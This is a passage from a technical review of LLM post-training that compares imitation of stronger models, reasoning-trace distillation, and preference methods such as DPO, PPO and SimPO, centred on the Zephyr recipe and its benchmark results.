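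A student model trained to imitate an answer can learn its content, because every token is a target. It can learn that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso from an answer that says so, but not from a verdict on which of two answers is better if both leave the name out. DPO uses the text of both answers as well as the verdict, so it can teach some content, but its push toward the chosen answer fades as soon as the margin between the two is large enough, whether or not the student has learned the facts in the chosen answer.

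## How far does imitating a stronger model's answers go?

The open chat models of 2023 copied ChatGPT's style very closely but gained very little of its knowledge, although SFT could in principle teach a student model anything its teacher writes down. Imitation has since achieved far more in mathematics and programming, where developers now train students on long, written-out reasoning instead of ordinary chat.

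### The False Promise experiments

In early 2023, several teams that had fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for instance, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models.

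They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and used SFT on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of this data was broad, combining about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They also made a narrow dataset for one task, Natural Questions, which tests short factual answers about subjects in Wikipedia. To build it, they repeatedly showed ChatGPT five sample questions with answers and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000.

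About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged about 70% of the imitation answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality of these answers surprised them at first.

On tests with definite answers, however, the broad imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These tests were MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't raise these scores, and the crowd workers' ratings also leveled off early. Using a larger base model improved both.

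The Natural Questions scores show the contrast between broad and narrow imitation. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data cut the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT by 7 points, while training on the much larger broad dataset widened it by 5.

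Both changes may be partly due to answer format. Natural Questions gives credit only when an answer exactly matches a stored one. Training a model to reply in friendly paragraphs can therefore lower its score on facts it knows, while training on 6,000 terse answers can raise its score just by teaching it the expected format. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

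### Why style is cheap and knowledge is not

To find out why the crowd workers were so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first to estimate how well a perfect copy would score.

| Measure of similarity to ChatGPT | Base LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
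|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Imitation models matched ChatGPT's tone with the smallest amount of data in the table, and its use of lists with 150 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model were asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling the two answers apart.

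Style is easy to copy because it repeats. Thousands of ChatGPT's answers contain lists, so thousands of training examples teach the student to write them. The base model can already write lists and confident prose, since the web is full of both, and only has to do so more often. But the date of a particular treaty might appear in one conversation out of 50,000 or in none, and learning it doesn't help with the date of the next treaty. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that a student would need imitation data on roughly the scale of pretraining to match ChatGPT broadly, and their dataset was at least a thousand times smaller.

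They conclude that a base model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to bring that knowledge out. On this view, imitating a better-informed teacher can do harm. When the teacher states a fact that the student doesn't know, SFT trains the student to assert something it has no basis for, so it learns to guess.

The success of the narrow dataset fits this account. The dataset's 6,000 questions can't have covered many of the answers in the test, so the 13-billion-parameter model probably learned most of the extra answers in earlier training, then learned from these questions to give them in the required form.

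### What the critique means for Zephyr

Gudibande and colleagues list several limits to their findings. ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead. They also used simple methods to collect data and trained only with SFT, leaving preference training on the stronger model's feedback untested. Zephyr's developers used essentially that approach five months later.

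The critique applies to Zephyr's first stage, which was broad imitation of GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the critique is right, that stage taught Mistral 7B to answer like an assistant but gave it little new knowledge. Zephyr scored lower than Llama-2-Chat-70B on MMLU and GSM8K, which is consistent with this, though a 7-billion-parameter model would probably score lower anyway.

Only the argument about knowledge applies to the DPO stage. But a chat model can improve without learning facts, for example by following instructions more closely or by more often giving the best answers it could already produce. The False Promise experiments don't rule out that DPO improved Zephyr in these ways.

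The early plateau in the crowd workers' ratings counts slightly in favor of preference training. If more ChatGPT conversations soon stop helping, more SFT on UltraChat would probably have done little for Zephyr, so its further gains in the DPO stage need an explanation other than more of the same imitation. Those gains could still come from GPT-4's judgment rather than the DPO algorithm.

The critique does cast doubt on how people measured those gains. Zephyr's best-known scores came from GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers, and in the False Promise experiments, GPT-4's ratings showed the same misleading trends as crowd workers' ratings.

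### A thousand examples without a teacher

In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view of fine-tuning in *LIMA*, though they did not imitate any chat model. They trained LLaMA 65B with SFT on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They selected and edited the answers so that they shared one helpful style, but kept the prompts as varied as possible.

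On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and Google Bard's 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer the model to a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, fine-tuned on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. In separate tests, a 7-billion-parameter model improved with more varied prompts and better answers, but not with up to 16 times as much data.

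Zhou and colleagues call their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. In one example, adding 30 sample conversations to the 1,000 single-turn examples raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogues from 45.2% to 76.1%.

If LIMA is right, the early open models could have learned to behave like assistants from a small set of human answers, without OpenAI's output, and imitation mainly saved their developers the labor of writing and selecting those answers. Gudibande and colleagues see the same practical use for imitation. However, the LIMA results come from crowd workers' preferences, a kind of evidence that the False Promise experiments found unreliable.

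*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests the idea on tasks with right answers. It compares a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from one task, either GSM8K or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific models were far more accurate on their tasks, so a thousand examples can improve more than style if they come from the task being tested. But when GPT-4o compared answers to the GSM8K problems, it chose the LIMA model's more often, although many of them were wrong.

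### Twelve datasets compared

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) gave the most direct reply to the critique. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of 12 datasets, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. The table shows some of their results.

| Training data | Source of the answers | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
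| ShareGPT | Chatbots, from conversations users shared | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 43.7 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| FLAN V2 | Existing language datasets | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | Existing datasets with human-written reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, unlike those in False Promise, ShareGPT data raised accuracy on knowledge, arithmetic and programming. The MMLU gain probably came from learning the answer format. Wang and colleagues gave the models no sample questions, so the base model had to infer what kind of answer was expected, while Gudibande and colleagues included five solved examples before each question. FLAN V2, which contains no ChatGPT output, also raised MMLU scores slightly more than ShareGPT did.

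The gain on GSM8K is harder to explain away, because Wang and colleagues gave the base model and the fine-tuned models the same eight worked examples. The gain depended heavily on what the teacher wrote. Baize and ShareGPT both consist of ChatGPT's output, but training on Baize lowered the GSM8K score, and its answers are on average about a seventh as long as ShareGPT's. The best single dataset for arithmetic was the human-written reasoning.

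Training settings may also explain some of the disagreement. Gudibande and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.002, 200 times the rate at which Zhou and colleagues started training LLaMA 65B. Unless the figure is a misprint, a rate that high could have damaged the base models' existing knowledge.

The effect of imitating ChatGPT is clearer at 65 billion parameters, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT and another on a mix of human-authored datasets. The ShareGPT model and the human-data model were almost equal in knowledge (61.3 and 60.4 on MMLU) and arithmetic (59.0 and 60.0 on GSM8K). On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, the ShareGPT model scored 73.6 and the human-data model 43.4. The ShareGPT model was also better at programming, with 56.2 against 44.6, but its score for question answering in other languages fell from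 56.8 to 31.6.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on a stronger model's answers overlearn its habit of refusing. On prompts designed to elicit hateful text, ChatGPT produced it in 27.7% of cases, but the 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model did so in only 2.5%.

They conclude that imitation can bring large gains if the data covers a wide enough range of skills. This modifies the critique more than it contradicts it, since Gudibande and colleagues had also found that a student model improves at what its imitation data contains.

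### Copying the reasoning along with the answer

Microsoft's Orca, another 2023 model, was an early attempt to put more information into each training example. Its developers had GPT-4 explain its answers step by step and trained Orca on the explanations. *TraceForge* (2026) places Orca in the same line of work as today's distilled reasoning models.

Explanations may transfer better than facts because steps such as setting up an equation or checking a result against the question recur in thousands of problems, much as lists recur in chat answers. A student model that learns these steps from one set of problems can use them on another.

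Developers could test this properly once reasoning models appeared. Before answering, these models write a long reasoning trace, in which they try approaches, check them and go back when one fails. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, using SFT without reinforcement learning.

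On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the problems and the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%. R1 solved 79.8%, and GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace, solved 9.3%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports an independent retest of the 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 52.3% (±6.3 points). On the 2025 contest, held after the model's release, it scored 39.0% (±5.9 points). The ranges are wide because each year's contest has only 30 problems, but both scores are still far above GPT-4o's 9.3%.

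DeepSeek-AI also tried reinforcement learning instead of imitation, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps with rewards for correct answers. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, about 26 points below the student of the same size that had imitated R1. This suggests that a smaller model can gain more from imitating a good teacher's text than from a sophisticated training algorithm. Reinforcement learning still mattered, since R1 had acquired its own reasoning ability that way.

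### What a student learns from a trace

A student model needs few traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on 17,000 R1 traces and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. If those traces averaged 8,793 tokens, as R1's did on contest problems from 2024, they totaled about 150 million tokens. That is the size of the largest dataset in the False Promise experiments, which had brought no improvement on any benchmark.

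Li and colleagues then damaged the traces in various ways to see which parts mattered. For these experiments they used 4,618 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and averaged the students' scores over four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
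| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |

Errors in the content of the answers reduced the gain only slightly unless every digit was scrambled, but putting the steps in the wrong order erased the gain entirely. The student model can't have learned much mathematics from calculations in which 70% of the digits were random. It more likely learned a way of working through problems that made better use of mathematics it had already learned.

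That way of working is more than surface style. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the student still used R1-like words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote answers nine times as long, but its average score fell to 53.5, below the starting model's. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also finds that a distilled model's choice of words closely resembles R1's. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this resemblance occurs alongside better reasoning but does not cause it.

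More data continues to help, whereas in 2023 the gains plateaued. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a series of open datasets of reasoning traces in mathematics, programming and science. On AIME 2025, 7-billion-parameter students scored 12.7% with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with about 1 million, and 53.3% with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved from one dataset to the next, so quantity doesn't explain the whole gain. Like Li and colleagues, Guha and Marten's team found that correctness mattered less than expected. None of the many methods they tried for filtering out bad answers brought a significant gain.

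Training on traces also helps much more than training on answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model, scored 3.4% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on questions and answers only, and 52% to 55% after fine-tuning on traces from recent commercial versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini. On MATH, a harder test, the traces helped much less, with scores of 12% to 16% against 11% without them. A 3-billion-parameter model may not have had enough mathematical ability for the traces to bring out.

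### Reasoning improves while knowledge does not

The strongest evidence that the critique still holds for knowledge comes from the same distilled models that did well in mathematics. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested them on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and on short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4 (SimpleQA). The table shows these results beside the AIME scores DeepSeek-AI reported.

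| Student's starting model | AIME 2024 after distillation | SimpleQA before and after | TriviaQA before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.0 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 28.5 | 79.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of its teacher's score in mathematics but only 26% of the teacher's score on SimpleQA, where it did worse than before distillation. All four students' average accuracy across the two factual tests fell. Yao and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches the format of long reasoning without teaching the student to search its memory effectively. They found that models trained this way tend to keep repeating the same mistaken reasoning in different words.

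Gudibande and colleagues were therefore right about broad knowledge, and the success of reasoning distillation fits their finding that targeted imitation works. The reasoning traces come mostly from mathematics, programming and science, and the large gains are in those subjects. They include gains on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Guha and colleagues' best student model scored 53.7%. But such questions often require calculation as well as facts, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned much science.

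Their pessimism about problem solving has not held up. They expected that closing the gap with closed models would take either better base models or an unwieldy amount of imitation data, but 17,000 traces were enough for a very large improvement in contest mathematics. Better base models probably helped too, since the student models of 2025 were built on much stronger base models than LLaMA. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay about Chinese AI companies, similarly says that output from the leading models gives a student model a quick start in reasoning but isn't the main source of those companies' progress.

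Zephyr had no such traces to learn from, since its training data came from ordinary chat models.

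## With the data held fixed, how much does the training method add?

Tunstall and colleagues ran the most direct test using Zephyr's own training data. They trained Mistral 7B in four ways and scored each version on both chat benchmarks. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-scoring answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
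| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |

Each stage was a single pass over its data. With the same starting SFT model, prompts and chosen answers, DPO scored 0.81 points higher than imitation on MT-Bench and 7.5 points higher on AlpacaEval. Using the rejected answers as well clearly helped on this data.

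Compared with the SFT model, though, DPO added only 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval gain is well within the margin of error. More than half of DPO's lead over imitation on MT-Bench, and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval, is there because imitation made the model worse. In Tunstall and colleagues' table, the extra SFT lowered the score by 0.45 points on MT-Bench and 7.1 on AlpacaEval, although they write that it made no difference. The AlpacaEval drop is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

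Tunstall and colleagues don't discuss why the imitation run did harm. One likely reason is the change of teacher, since most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models that GPT-4 rated below GPT-3.5-Turbo, which generated UltraChat. The learning rate may also matter. Their peak rate for SFT is 40 times their rate for DPO, so a pass of SFT probably changes the model far more. With a lower rate, the imitation run might have done no harm, and DPO's lead on MT-Bench would then have been about half as large.

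DPO without SFT scores very low mostly because the model doesn't handle the chat format properly. Tunstall and colleagues print a sample in which this model answers a riddle about a race correctly, then keeps producing the markers that separate chat turns. DPO trains a model toward one answer in each pair and away from the other. Both answers follow the same chat format, so the two effects on format probably cancel and teach a base model little about when to stop.

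The released Zephyr was trained with three passes of DPO instead of one and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60 on AlpacaEval. The full DPO stage therefore added 0.70 points on MT-Bench and about 5 on AlpacaEval, which is more than the margin of error. Tunstall and colleagues didn't train an imitation model for three passes, so this larger gain has no matching control. They also chose one pass of SFT and three of DPO by comparing several combinations on MT-Bench, which probably inflates Zephyr's score there slightly. When they gave the model more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training lowered its scores.

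Tunstall and colleagues include a sample conversation that they say they hand-picked to show the improvement from DPO. The prompt describes a start-up that invests $8,000 in its first year and half that amount in its second. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and the DPO model correctly gave $12,000. Asked about a third year on the same pattern, the DPO model correctly worked out $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

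### The same recipe on Llama 2

The Tülu 2 models show the effect of Zephyr's DPO stage on a different base model at three sizes. Each cell gives the scores before and after DPO, from Ivison and colleagues (2023).

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
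| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Average length of AlpacaEval answers | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

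AlpacaEval scores rose steeply at every model size, but the MT-Bench score didn't change at 7B, where Zephyr had gained 0.70. Answers also got longer, by 15% at 7B and about 40% at 70B, which may account for some of the AlpacaEval gain.

The largest loss was in languages other than English, and it grew with model size. Ivison and colleagues blame the training data, which was mostly English at both stages. Longer answers could also contribute, since TydiQA is scored by word overlap with a reference answer and extra words lower the score. In their average over seven tests (all of the above except MT-Bench), the 7B model gained 1.6 points from DPO, the 13B model gained 0.1, and the 70B model lost 1.7.

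Toxic text dropped with DPO at 7B, but Zephyr, which had the same DPO settings and preference data, still wrote toxic text for 64% of the same prompts. The base model or the SFT data must account for most of that difference.

These results don't isolate the effect of DPO, because Ivison and colleagues didn't train a version of Tülu 2 to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen answers, or one with a different preference algorithm. They tested a different preference algorithm the following year.

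### DPO and PPO on identical data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model, which had no preference training. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using prompts from the same dataset for PPO. They trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs used for DPO. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of their cleaned UltraFeedback, and scored the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8.

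| Preference data | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by users) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (votes on a forum) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues report a maximum advantage of 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. PPO led by 2.9 points in programming, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems without being shown how, which may explain the reasoning gain.

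The gaps on individual datasets are small and could be noise. In a separate test of training speed, Ivison and colleagues report a score of 61.7, not 62.2, for what they describe as the same UltraFeedback setup with PPO. If two runs of one recipe can differ by half a point, PPO's 0.1-point lead on HH-RLHF is not meaningful evidence on its own. The case for PPO rests on its lead in all five comparisons.

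The speed test also hints at how much PPO gains from training on the model's own new answers. Ivison and colleagues cut training from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers in larger batches, which meant some were slightly out of date by the time the model trained on them. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score. One comparison of this size can't prove much, but it is consistent with PPO's advantage coming from on-policy data.

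DPO on UltraFeedback took 9 hours to train. PPO took three days, plus roughly ten hours beforehand to train the reward model, and more than 95% of those three days went to generating answers. For most teams in 2023, a one-point gain would not have justified the extra time.

### Why data ranked above the algorithm

Ivison and colleagues also held the algorithm fixed and varied the data. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, most of them at full size this time.

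| Average after DPO | Preference data |
|---|---|
| 61.0 | UltraFeedback, using the mean of GPT-4's four ratings |
| 60.3 | UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's overall score |
| 59.2 | Nectar |
| 57.8 to 58.1 | HH-RLHF, HelpSteer, StackExchange |
| 56.9 to 57.2 | Capybara, Orca Pairs, AlpacaFarm with GPT-4's preferences, SHP-2, PRM800k |
| 56.8 | None (SFT model) |
| 56.2 | AlpacaFarm with human preferences |
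| 54.7 | Chatbot Arena 2023 |
| 51.5 | Chatbot Arena 2024 |

From this they rank the quality of the preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts that PPO trains on. Data comes first because, in the equal-sized runs, DPO on UltraFeedback scored 61.0, while PPO on the best of the other four datasets scored 58.7. A team with ordinary data would have gained far more by getting UltraFeedback than by switching to PPO.

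Ivison and colleagues credit good preference data with improvements of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. Knowledge hardly changed, with all 14 models scoring within a point of the SFT model on MMLU. The truthfulness gain doesn't simply come from test prompts leaking into the training data, as Zephyr's could have, because they used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts. When they trained on those 811 prompts alone, truthfulness fell slightly.

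The ranking depends somewhat on what the study compared. It tested 14 datasets but only two algorithms, so the data had more chances to produce an extreme result. The two worst datasets, both made up of Chatbot Arena votes, improved the model's instruction following but lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Without the Arena data, the range across datasets shrinks to 4.8 points, which is still four times PPO's largest lead over DPO.

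Ivison and colleagues tested what made UltraFeedback so good by building three smaller versions of it, each with 10,000 prompts and answers from only one part of the pool of 17 models. GPT-4 had judged the answers in all three. The version from the strongest models, including GPT-4 itself, gave an average score of 57.3. The version from the middle of the pool gave 58.1, and the one from the weakest models, such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, gave 57.5. They conclude that GPT-4's judgments mattered more than the quality of the answers it judged.

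That result counts against the idea that DPO worked by exposing students to better text. If it had, answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo should have helped more than answers from Pythia. The result counts less strongly against distillation in general, since all three versions used GPT-4's judgments. The differences between the versions were also small, and all three fell well short of the full dataset, which has six times as many prompts and pairs answers from strong models with answers from weak ones.

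Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the PPO model's GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. New prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. With the large reward model and GSM8K's own training questions as prompts, PPO raised the GSM8K score to 62, from 46 for the SFT model. Adding general math and programming prompts gave no overall gain.

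### When PPO should beat DPO in theory

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with the older method of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, in cases where the ideal conditions that make the two equivalent don't hold.

With unlimited data, the outcome depends on which network is too limited for its job.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
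|---|---|---|
| Chat model can represent the ideal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Chat model can't | Two-stage method at least as good | Either may win |

If the reward model is good and the chat model is limited, the two-stage method first learns the true reward and then finds the best chat model possible within that limit. DPO fits the limited chat model directly to the preference labels, and the model that fits the labels best doesn't always have the highest reward. If the reward model is the more limited of the two, it loses information that DPO would have kept.

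DPO has a further disadvantage when data is limited. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. In DPO, however, the chat model has to turn that score into a probability for every token, which means estimating at each point how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. Those estimates can depend on many features even when the reward depends on a few simple ones.

Shi and colleagues prove that, on an artificial task with two-token answers, a reward model can learn from fewer preference pairs than DPO. Suppose only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward and the dataset has $n$ pairs. The reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, but DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, $k \log d$ is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. The reward model gets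 this advantage only if its training is designed to find a solution that uses few features, which standard reward-model training is not.

They also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, especially when there were fewer pairs.

Their theory makes sense of some conflicting results. They cite PPO's lead over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' work as a case with a good reward model, and attribute an early result in which DPO beat PPO to a weak reward model. The theory doesn't predict how large the gap should be for a model like Zephyr, and it gives no reason to expect DPO to get more out of UltraFeedback than PPO with a decent reward model would.

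### Nine losses on Zephyr's data

DPO soon had many competitors that also learn from stored pairs but use a different loss. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared nine losses, including DPO's and their own, on Zephyr's setup. They trained Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, then trained the resulting model on UltraFeedback with each loss, tuning each loss's settings separately.

They graded the results on MT-Bench and two harder tests. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and its length-controlled score corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical prompts and compares each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4.

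| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 7.3 |

On MT-Bench, the test that made Zephyr famous, six of the nine models, each trained with a different loss, scored between 7.2 and 7.4, and all nine beat the SFT model. The DPO model didn't score highest, but a lead of 0.1 means little. Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random.

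The other two tests separate the losses much more clearly. On AlpacaEval 2, scores for the different losses span 11.7 points, while DPO gained 6.7 over SFT. SimPO gained nearly twice as much as DPO from the same pairs, so the choice of loss does matter. Only SimPO and R-DPO, a version of DPO with a correction for length, beat plain DPO on this test.

SimPO changes the DPO loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

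SimPO drops DPO's reference model and scores each answer by its log-probability divided by its length in tokens, $|y|$. It trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by at least a margin $\gamma$. This score is the average log-probability per token, which is roughly what matters when the model generates text. A model can do well on DPO's loss without giving the chosen answer the higher average. Meng and colleagues found that the rejected answer still had the higher average in nearly half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own reward.

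Most of SimPO's advantage comes from dividing by length. Without that step, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's. Others have since added length normalization to DPO. For example, Djuhera and colleagues used this version to train all eight models in their 2025 comparison of datasets.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the comparison of losses on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, but scores the models with the standard academic tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard instead of a GPT-4 grader. No loss did best throughout, and those that did well on one test or starting model often did less well on another.

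### Twenty versions of DPO, five runs each

Results from a single training run per method can depend heavily on luck. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 versions of the loss, five times each, in the same code. The training pairs were the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. Li then measured accuracy on the test problems, which doesn't require an AI grader.

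Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and the other methods ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point, and model size by about 50.

That estimate seems too confident. ORPO, the best loss, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but with only five runs each, a real gain of that size can easily miss the corrected significance threshold. The verdict on SimPO is also doubtful, because Li lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for it, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO's rewards are already small because it averages over tokens, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes them tiny compared with the margin.

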